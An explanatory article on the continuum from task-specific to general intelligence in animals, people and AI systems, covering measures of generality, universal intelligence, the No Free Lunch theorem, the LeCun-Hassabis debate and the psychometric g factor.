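# Specialised and general intelligence as a continuum, in animals and machines

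## What makes a system task-specific or general

Animals, people and machines differ in how many kinds of problem they can handle. A pocket calculator only does arithmetic. A dog finds food, learns the way home, reads its owner's mood and picks up tricks its ancestors never needed. Psychologists, biologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call the calculator specialised, or task-specific, and the dog more general. They usually treat the difference as one of degree, with every system falling somewhere between doing only one thing and coping with anything. It is hard to place a system on this range because "general" has several meanings, and a system can rank high on one and low on another.

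A chess engine, a Clark's nutcracker, a frontier language model and an ordinary adult person show the range from task-specific to general. A chess engine is a program that plays chess, now far better than any human, and has no other use. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries pine seeds in thousands of places every autumn and finds many of them months later from memory. A frontier language model is one of the most capable current programs of the kind behind AI chatbots. It learned from an enormous amount of text and will attempt almost any task a user can describe.

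### The basic terms

A *task* is a kind of problem with its own inputs, permitted actions and standard of success. In chess, the input is the position on the board, the permitted actions are the legal moves, and the standard is the result of the game. A *domain* is a family of related tasks. Navigation, for example, includes finding a buried seed, getting home in the dark and reading a street map. The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of choice. Someone could treat chess openings and endgames as two tasks, so any count of tasks depends partly on how they are divided.

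*Breadth* is the range of tasks or domains in which a system reaches a stated standard. A person who cooks, drives, keeps accounts and gets by in two languages has more breadth than a chess engine. *Capability* is how difficult the tasks are that a system can do, and at chess the engine is far more capable than the person. This distinction dates back to at least 1927, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike, quoted in *From Tasks to Tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), separated "altitude" (the difficulty at which someone still succeeds at a given rate) from "width" (the rate of success at a given altitude) and "area" (the total number of tasks done correctly). Two people can have the same area but different altitudes. *Generality* is how evenly competence is spread across the tasks.

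*Adaptability* is how quickly a system learns tasks it wasn't built or trained for, and how wide a range of them it can learn. A person who learns an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes is showing adaptability. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance in another. This effect can be helpful, as when knowing Spanish makes Italian easier to learn, or harmful, as when a tennis player's habits make them play worse in their first game of squash.

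These terms describe what a system does, while others describe the mechanisms inside it. A *domain-specific mechanism* serves only one domain; the nutcracker's memory for its caches would be an example, if the bird uses it for nothing else. Psychologists call such a mental mechanism a *module*. A *domain-general mechanism* serves many domains. For example, people use working memory (the capacity to hold a few things in mind at once) for mental arithmetic, conversation and chess. Broad behaviour does not prove that a general mechanism produces it. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes a "big-switch" approach, in which a robot recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program. With enough programs, the robot would have a wide repertoire, but the switch would be its only general part.

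### Four meanings of "more general"

Someone who says that a person is more general than a nutcracker may be making any of four claims.

The plainest sense in which people are more general is that they have a larger repertoire, meaning they do more kinds of thing to an acceptable standard. Repertoire is hard to count because the result depends on which tasks are listed. A list of office tasks favours language models, but a list that includes changing a nappy or landing on a branch does not. A very wide repertoire can also be mistaken for an open-ended one. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, argued that the language models of that year seemed general to their users because their training text covered a broad range of tasks compared with any individual human mind. He called them "closed-scope" because, in his view, they could not apply what they had learned to contexts very different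 from those in their training text. The models have changed a great deal since 2023, so his verdict may be out of date, but a wide repertoire is still different from an open-ended one.

The claim may instead be that the more general system succeeds consistently at everything up to some level of difficulty. Suppose two pupils each solve 60 problems from a set of 100 that ranges evenly from easy to hard. One solves the 60 easiest, and the other solves a mix of easy and hard ones. The second has solved harder problems, but the first is more general. Hernández-Orallo has built a measure of individual generality on this idea. In this sense, a system can be very general without being very capable, like a helper who manages every simple chore in the house and no difficult one.

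Another view puts more weight on how fast a system learns something new than on what it can already do. Hernández-Orallo redefines the aim of AI as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The remaining claim is that a system is more general if evolution or a designer put less knowledge of its tasks into it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on a great deal of chess knowledge from its makers, and Hernández-Orallo remarks that one could credit the victory to the research team, helped by a powerful computer. Chollet makes the claim more precise by distinguishing two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system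 has not met, while developer-aware generalisation requires that the developer has not met them either. If a programmer foresees an opening trap and writes in the reply, a program that handles the trap the first time it comes up shows only system-centric generalisation. For animals, evolution takes the developer's role. A young nutcracker hiding seeds in its first autumn has never done so before, but its ancestors did it for many generations.

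Here is roughly where the four cases fall. The placements are judgements, and several would move if the list of tasks changed.

| | Repertoire | Consistency | Learning new tasks | Task knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Very high within chess, nil outside it | None without an engineer's help | Much in Deep Blue; only the rules in AlphaZero |
| Clark's nutcracker | The tasks of a wild bird's life | High on those tasks | Very fast for new cache sites, slow for most other things | Much, from evolution |
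| Frontier language model | Very wide in text and code, little that needs a body | Uneven by human standards | Fast from written instructions, after very long training | Little in the learning program |
| Person | Wide, including bodily and social tasks | Fairly even on everyday tasks | Fast over a wide range | Some; how much is in dispute |

These criteria don't produce a single ranking. The engine has the narrowest repertoire, yet it performs more consistently across chess positions than any person. AlphaZero, a program that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules and learned by playing against itself, so it probably began with less knowledge of its task than a nutcracker chick has of storing food. Once trained for chess, it could only play chess. It is therefore probably more general than the bird when judged by built-in knowledge, but far less general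 when judged by repertoire.

Whether a language model or a person looks more general also depends on the measure. The model's learning program contains almost nothing about law or cookery, which makes it look more general than a person, who is born with some evolved dispositions. But the model needed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet warns that experimenters can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and that both hide how well the system generalises. So a system with little built-in knowledge is not necessarily a quick learner. The nutcracker, by contrast, learns one sort of fact extremely quickly, very likely because evolution prepared it to.

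### Testing a task and testing an ability

Placing a system on the scale requires a test, and the choice of test favours one meaning of "general" over another. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, contrasts task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does what its designers made it for, with ability-oriented evaluation, which characterises the system by its cognitive abilities.

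The task-oriented approach has a simple formula. Number the problems from 1 to n. Let s₁ be the score to expect from the system on the first problem, s₂ the score on the second, and so on, and let w₁, w₂ and the rest be the weights of the problems, which add up to one. The average performance, as Hernández-Orallo defines it, is then

$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n.$$

Each score is an average over many attempts, because a system's performance can vary between attempts. A delivery robot might complete 90% of its trips on an easy route and 50% on a hard one. If the easy route makes up four fifths of its work, its overall score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the two routes are equally common, its overall score is 0.70. The overall score therefore depends on both the robot and the mix of problems. The scores also have to be on comparable scales, because a problem marked out of 10,000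 will far outweigh one marked out of 1.

This is enough for a robot that will only ever drive those two routes, but it is not much help for a system that will meet tasks nobody has listed. The ability-oriented approach is meant for such systems. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability is necessary for those tasks but not always sufficient. Driving, for example, requires more than spatial ability. An ability is a construct that researchers infer from task results, since they cannot observe it directly. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a later chapter by Hernández-Orallo, proposes a list of 14 such abilities for describing AI systems.

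A performance-oriented report on maze solving gives a system's score on a set of mazes. A capability-oriented report, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes it, estimates the system's maze-solving ability by relating its results to the demands of each maze. The distinction matters when a test is too easy. Two systems may both score 99% on small mazes but perform very differently on large ones, which can't be predicted from the scores alone.

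The same test can measure ability in one kind of subject and only task performance in another. Chollet points out that no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, which could have served for many other skills. Chess strength is therefore some evidence of general ability in a person, but in an engine it is evidence only of skill at chess. Chollet argues that the "intelligence" a chess engine displays is that of the researchers who wrote the program.

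A longer list of tasks does not solve this problem, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one, and the test still measures skills. Chollet cites ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests because its author had worked out how to solve them and coded the solution. He proposes testing systems on a range of tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. An annual general game playing competition, which began in 2005, partly meets this requirement, because the programs receive the rules of each game only when play starts. Yet Hernández-Orallo judged that many programs that do well in the competition would fail at a collection of Atari video games, and that programs good at the video games would do just as badly in the competition. Language models make the requirement harder to meet, since their training text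 covers so much of what people have written that few written tests are certain to be new to them.

Hernández-Orallo matches task-oriented evaluation to specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation to general ones. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object that real systems do not fit this division neatly. Many specialised machines work among people and other machines in changing surroundings, where success already requires abilities that hold up across conditions. A robot that can navigate, for example, has to manage in different light and around different obstacles, so one successful trip from A to B shows little. The objection seems right for most machines used outside the laboratory, but it does not apply to the chess engine, because a chessboard never changes.

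### Where the contrast came from

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed an early attempt at a general machine, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in 1957, and Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists its parts as states, operators that change them, a procedure for finding differences between the present state and the goal, and a table linking each difference to operators that might reduce it. If the goal is to be in Leeds and the present state is being in London, the difference is distance, the table links distance to taking a train, and reaching the station becomes a new subgoal. GPS uses the same procedure for every problem, but someone has to supply the states, operators and table for each new area.

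McCarthy (1986), in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of problem solving from the particular domain. He thought it had failed as a general solver because most problems do not come as expressions to transform, and most of the knowledge they need does not fit into rules of that form. AI programs still lacked generality, he wrote, and one symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it completely. His example of a narrow system was MYCIN, a medical program that had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness but could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

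Labels for the two ends of the continuum came later. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997. A conference series that began in 2006 and a 2007 book of that title, co-edited by Goertzel, spread the phrase among researchers. The opposite term was "narrow AI". Goertzel describes narrow systems much as McCarthy had, saying that a person usually has to reprogram them if the context or task changes slightly.

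Psychology has its own version of this debate. Evolutionary psychologists describe the mind as largely a collection of special-purpose adaptations, each of which solved a problem that human ancestors faced. The philosopher John Locke described it as a blank slate, a general process that turns any experience into knowledge and skill. Chollet traces AI's two ways of defining intelligence to these two views of the mind, and thinks both views are probably wrong. Separate evidence for something general comes from Charles Spearman, who found early in the twentieth century that people's results on seemingly unrelated mental tests correlate, and attributed the correlation to a general factor, *g*. The correlation alone does not identify the mechanisms that produce it, so it is compatible with a mind made of modules.

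Both fields also have yet to settle whether the scale has a break in it. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" is that creating systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from creating systems with much narrower scope and weaker generalisation. If he is right, the continuum has a break somewhere, and a builder of narrow systems cannot reach the general end by adding tasks one at a time. He acknowledges that AI researchers are nowhere near agreement on the hypothesis.

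## Whether any system can be fully general

A system at the upper end of the continuum would cope with any task. Before asking whether such a system could exist, we have to define "any task" and decide how to combine success across all tasks. The best-known attempt is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which informally defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turns that definition into a formula.

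### A score over every computable environment

In this set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment answers with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but nobody tells it what earns reward, so it has to find out. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits the same scheme. The universal intelligence of an agent is

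$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The agent's score, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its expected rewards over all environments in E, each multiplied by the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

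Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million. The weights have to be unequal because E has infinitely many members, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. The weighting rewards agents that expect the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

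Specialists do badly on this measure. Deep Blue would earn a very high reward at chess but little anywhere else, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table and usually repeats whatever worked best. This program would be hopeless at chess but would pick up simple regularities in a great many environments, so it would score higher.

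A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and the evidence so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Programs can in principle come arbitrarily close to its score, for instance by storing AIXI's early moves in a huge table. Even AIXI does not succeed everywhere, since E includes environments that give no reward whatever the agent does. The highest possible score is therefore the best achievable weighted average, which does not require success at every task.

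No program can work out K for every environment either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score can only be approached in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time, and testing agents on a large sample of environments.

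### The reference machine

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Some concentration of this kind is unavoidable, because when infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, nearly all of that total must come from a finite number of environments. Which environments those are is open to choice, and in Legg and Hutter's formula it depends on the reference machine.

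A task that takes one line in a programming language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter thought this would matter little, because a translating program lets one machine run another's programs, so K, the length of the shortest program for a task, changes by at most the length of the translator.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this reassurance fails for intelligence scores, because an environment's weight is 2^−K. Adding a ten-bit translator barely changes the length of a long program, but it divides the environment's weight by 1,024. A perverse choice of machine can therefore give every ordinary environment negligible weight.

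Suppose the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment that looks only at the agent's first action. One action brings full reward for ever, and the other brings none. An agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. With constructions like this, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to zero, and that any computable rule of behaviour, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter co-wrote its original definition.

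These machines can be criticised as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say in general what a natural machine is. One attempt weighted machines by how easily they simulate one another, and it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short translator to and from a trusted machine, but then the choice of trusted machine needs a justification. Deep Blue would probably still rank below a flexible learner on any machine chosen in good faith, but the formula does not supply the judgement about which choices are reasonable. Counting the tasks a system can do raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because someone has to choose the list of tasks.

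### The No Free Lunch theorem

One way to avoid choosing is to treat all problems alike, which is possible when there are finitely many. This leads to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. People often cite it as proof that a general-purpose learner cannot exist.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a no-free-lunch result for classification. A problem is any function that assigns each input in a finite set one label from another finite set. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and guesses the rest, and its loss is the share of those guesses that are wrong. If every function is equally likely, every learner has the same expected loss, (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, the expected loss is one half, the same as for tossing a coin.

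Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either edible ("yes") or not ("no"). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions that assign a "yes" or "no" to each kind. Two learners find out about A and B and have to guess C. One guesses that C is like B, and the other guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | "C is like B" | "C is the opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
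| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight, and no other learner would do better. Once a learner has seen A and B, exactly two functions remain possible, and they differ only on C, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The examples don't help because, when all the functions are weighted equally, A and B give no information about C. Lattimore and Hutter use the sky to show how strange that assumption is. If every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

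Now suppose the mushrooms tend to be alike, so that "all edible" and "none edible" each have a probability of 35%, and the other six functions have 5% each. The learner that guesses "like B" is now right with a probability of 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.80, and the other learner with a probability of 0.20. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the general point that a learner generalises well to the extent that its assumptions match how likely the different problems are.

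Lattimore and Hutter note that unequal probabilities alone are not enough. If A and B always match but C is a fair coin toss, the eight functions are far from equally likely, but a learner that has seen A and B gets C right only half the time. The unseen cases have to be connected to the seen ones, and the learner has to favour the right sort of connection.

Whether the world offers such connections across many domains at once is partly an empirical question, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that it does. Almost all the problems that the theorem averages over have no pattern. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets can be compressed a great deal. They also took neural networks designed for recognising images and gave them tables of data about advertising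 clicks and airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. The networks generalised on these too, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. Language models, including untrained ones with random settings, also showed a bias towards simple patterns in number sequences.

These experiments are good evidence that one learner can be useful in domains its designers never considered, but they do not show that it is the best in each. People also tend to collect data where they already suspect a pattern, so the datasets may make the world look somewhat more regular than it is. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm beats chance when simpler problems are more likely, but they call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

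Legg and Hutter used the same reasoning against critics who thought that the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, and their formula does not. But Goldblum and colleagues describe another version that makes no assumption about likelihood. In this version, for every learner there is some problem on which it will very probably do badly while another learner gets everything right. No learner can therefore be fully general in the literal sense of doing well at every learning problem. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will ever meet the problems on which a given learner does badly.

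### Are people general?

The theorem came up again in a recent argument about human beings. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". On this account, evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. The paper's other authors are Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had already been making the argument in public.

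Chess is the main example. Magnus Carlsen, widely thought to be the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that humans in general are bad at it. Echolocation, which bats and some other animals use to find their way by listening to echoes, is another task that people cannot do at a high level. People find walking easy and chess hard, although chess has proved much easier for computers.

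LeCun has also made the point by counting. A million binary inputs can form 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with about 301,000 digits. A yes-or-no function gives an answer for every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. If we assume that 10^16 bits are enough to describe a brain completely, there are at most 2^(10^16) different brains, and the exponent has 17 digits instead of 301,000. Brains of that size could therefore compute almost none of the functions.

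The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that no system is fully general, not which systems are more general than others. Nearly all of those functions have no pattern and no description much shorter than the full list of answers, so no learner could generalise on them. The count also gives practically the same result, almost zero, for a person, a nutcracker, a chess engine and any computer anyone will ever build.

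Systems that all fall short of full generality can still differ greatly in how general they are. People and chimpanzees both fail at practically all of LeCun's functions, but people have learned algebra, ocean navigation and flying aircraft, and chimpanzees have learned none of these. Evolution can hardly have prepared people directly for such skills. It also matters little that some specialist can always beat a more general system at a particular task. With the combination written on a slip of paper, anyone can open a safe that would defeat the cleverest person without it, but nobody thinks the paper is comparable to a locksmith.

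Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes Hassabis as calling brains "in fact extremely general". As Goldfeder and colleagues report the argument, a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

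A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program. People can be compared to one because a patient person with a pencil and endless paper can work through any program by hand. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to such a machine. Even if they are, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. For example, if a chess program needs a billion operations to choose a move, an ordinary computer finishes in about a second, while a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years.

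Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. A cheap laptop is also general in the Turing-machine sense if someone keeps adding memory, and so is the computer that runs a chess engine, so this sense of "general" can't separate a person from either. Hassabis's position is stronger if it rests on learning. People often work out for themselves how to do a new job, whereas a laptop can run any program but needs someone to supply it. But this is a claim about what people learn in a realistic amount of time, which the theory of Turing machines doesn't settle.

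### A classification of definitions, and a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop aiming at "artificial general intelligence". To support this, they sort existing definitions along two axes. One axis separates systems that can *learn* to do tasks from systems that can *do* them straight away. The other is the scope of the tasks, which may be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then ask whether each definition is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess.

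In their view, every well-known definition fails at least one of these tests. They consider Hassabis's definition, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, inconsistent because it calls a human range of abilities general. They make the same objection to Chollet's definition, which is based on learning efficiency, although it is the closest to their own. They object that nobody could assess OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments.

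Goldfeder and colleagues seem too quick to classify Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a measure of ability rather than adaptability. The agent in the formula does not know which environment it is in and loses reward until it works that out, so its score depends heavily on how quickly it learns. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. This would follow if every task needed a separate share of effort, but effort spent on one task often helps with others, as learning to read helps with many different books. They accept that tasks can share structure, but stress that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one harms another.

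As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. This is a sensible target in many ways, since it does not require a system to be good at everything from the start. But a system that could learn any human task to a superhuman standard would be more general than any person, at least in its ability to adapt. The definition also depends on which tasks outside the human range are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "utility". Measuring the speed of learning also requires a set of tasks, which again raises the problem of how to weight them.

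### Intelligence tied to tasks and contexts

Barack and Jaegle (2022) take a more radical view in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, its culture and the other agents around it, rather than to the agent alone. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately, so it makes no sense to look for that ability in the battery.

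Barack and Jaegle's main illustration contrasts Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred is brilliant by the standards of his time, yet George makes far better tools with much less effort. George would score higher on a modern aptitude test, but not on a test of the skills Fred needed. Raising both of them from birth in George's world would not settle who is more intelligent either, because Fred succeeded partly by submitting to a long apprenticeship, which might not help him there. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is always relative to particular tasks and contexts, that there is no common scale for comparing agents, and that AGI in the strict sense is impossible.

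The example of Fred and George shows that a single test can mislead badly when people come from different worlds. It is less convincing as an argument that no system can be fully general. One objection is that somebody might build a machine that beats the best human at every task humans now do. Barack and Jaegle reply that such a machine would belong to a new context, in which people would have new tools as well, so the comparison is unfair to people. The comparison may be unfair, but that does not show that nobody could build the machine.

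They also accept that some features of a context can vary without creating a new agent-in-context, since otherwise Otto, a man who finds his way with a notebook, would have one intelligence in the morning and another in the evening. They do not say which features can vary, but once some variation is allowed, we can ask how much an agent can tolerate before its performance collapses. An agent that tolerates more is more general in an ordinary sense of the word.

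### What is left once the words are clear

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is over the meaning of "general". If it means being able to handle every computable problem under realistic limits, LeCun denies that people are general, and Hassabis never claimed they were, since his argument allows unlimited time and memory. If it means being able to learn a very wide range of useful things, Goldfeder and colleagues more or less agree that people are general, writing that they have "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

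That last qualification is an empirical claim, and it is open to doubt. Writing is only a few thousand years old and computer programming less than a century, so evolution can't have selected people for either. People may manage both by reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes, but then the evolved range is much wider than a list of ancestral tasks would suggest. The phrase would need a sharper definition before anyone could test the claim. Machines do some of these things better, but that doesn't support the qualification, because a person can program worse than a machine and still have learned to do it with no evolved preparation.

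The two sides may also disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want separate specialists, which engineers would combine where necessary. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at predicting protein structures. Goldblum and colleagues expect one flexible learner to serve many domains, because real problems share so much structure. The positions are partly compatible, since a single learning method could produce many specialists. They conflict over whether training one system on many tasks reduces its performance on each task by more than the tasks' shared structure improves it, and neither the No Free Lunch theorem nor a count of functions can settle that.

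## Correlated performance across tasks and the g factor

Psychologists have mostly studied general intelligence by giving many people many different tests and checking whether those who did well on one also did well on the others, rather than by counting and weighting tasks. When scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a *positive manifold* and the statistical factor that summarises it *g*. The method is more than a century old, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

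### From a table of scores to a first factor

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each person and one column for each test. Tests have different scales, so the analyst standardises every score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every test then has a variance of 1. Next, the analyst calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that each person has the same standardised score on both tests, and 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relationship.

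Suppose the tests cover vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory for digits, and every pair correlates at 0.3. The correlation matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, provided the squares of the weights add up to one. Every pair of tests has the same correlation here, so each test gets a weight of one half. The entries of the correlation matrix add up to 4 × 1 + 12 × 0.3 = 7.6, and multiplying by ½ × ½ gives the component a variance of 1.9. This accounts for 47.5% of the four tests' total variance of 4. The other three components have a variance of 0.7 each.

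The first component accounts for nearly half the variance partly because there are only four tests. Even if the tests did not correlate at all, it would account for 25%, because all four components would have equal shares. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so twelve tests at 0.3 would give only 36%.

Factor analysis, a related method, divides each score into a part the tests share and a part specific to one test, which includes luck. In the example, a single common factor accounts for 30% of the variance instead of 47.5%, and with uncorrelated tests it would account for none. Some researchers report components and others report factors, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

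### The g factor in people

Since Spearman described the positive manifold in 1904, psychologists have found it in many populations and sets of tests. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better at spatial puzzles, remember more and work faster. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the share of variance explained by the general factor, g, at 40 to 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% for the first component. g therefore leaves roughly half of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

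The g factor seems to depend little on which tests are used, as long as they are varied. Krakauer cites research in which the g factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, so psychologists place further factors below g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (often called crystallised intelligence), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Quantitative reasoning is a narrow ability under fluid reasoning. Broad abilities can change differently with age. Fluid ability declines while crystallised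 ability is more stable, as Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026) note in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*.

Psychologists take g seriously partly because it predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. But g describes how people differ. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no variance to analyse and so no g, however able they were. A strong g factor also does not imply high ability, because taking 20 points off every score leaves the correlations unchanged. Gignac and a colleague have argued that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold among AI systems and not to human-level ability. On that definition, a group of weak AI systems could show artificial general intelligence.

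### A common factor without a common mechanism

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed that it was the speed of mental processing, or a network that links the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. These are claims about what Krakauer calls *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes the correlations, as distinct from *psychometric g*, which is only the first component of a set of test scores. Someone can accept psychometric g and still doubt that any single capacity causes the correlations.

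The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor could appear in test scores without a single general ability behind it. In a simple version of his sampling model, the mind has 1,000 small independent elements, and each test draws on a random 300 of them. A person's score is the sum of those elements. Two tests share about 90 elements (30% of 300), so their correlation is about 90/300 = 0.3. Four such tests give almost exactly the matrix worked out above, with a first component that explains about 47.5% of the variance. Yet only about eight of the 1,000 elements contribute to all four tests, and those eight have no special importance.

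Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, holds that a test item requires some processes specific to its domain and some executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests from many domains require the executive processes, so these overlap across tests more than the domain-specific ones do. The executive processes are also a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the intermediate results in a long calculation will get it wrong however well they know their multiplication tables. On this theory, the overlap produces the positive manifold, and g is a summary of the overlapping processes rather than a cause. Mutualism, the idea that separate abilities help one another to grow during childhood, can also explain positive correlations without a single cause.

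Researchers can't tell from a correlation matrix which of these explanations is right, because all of them can produce the same matrix. The predictive value of g doesn't settle the question either, because g could predict outcomes without causing the test scores, just as a school's average exam result predicts where its pupils will go next without causing any pupil's mark.

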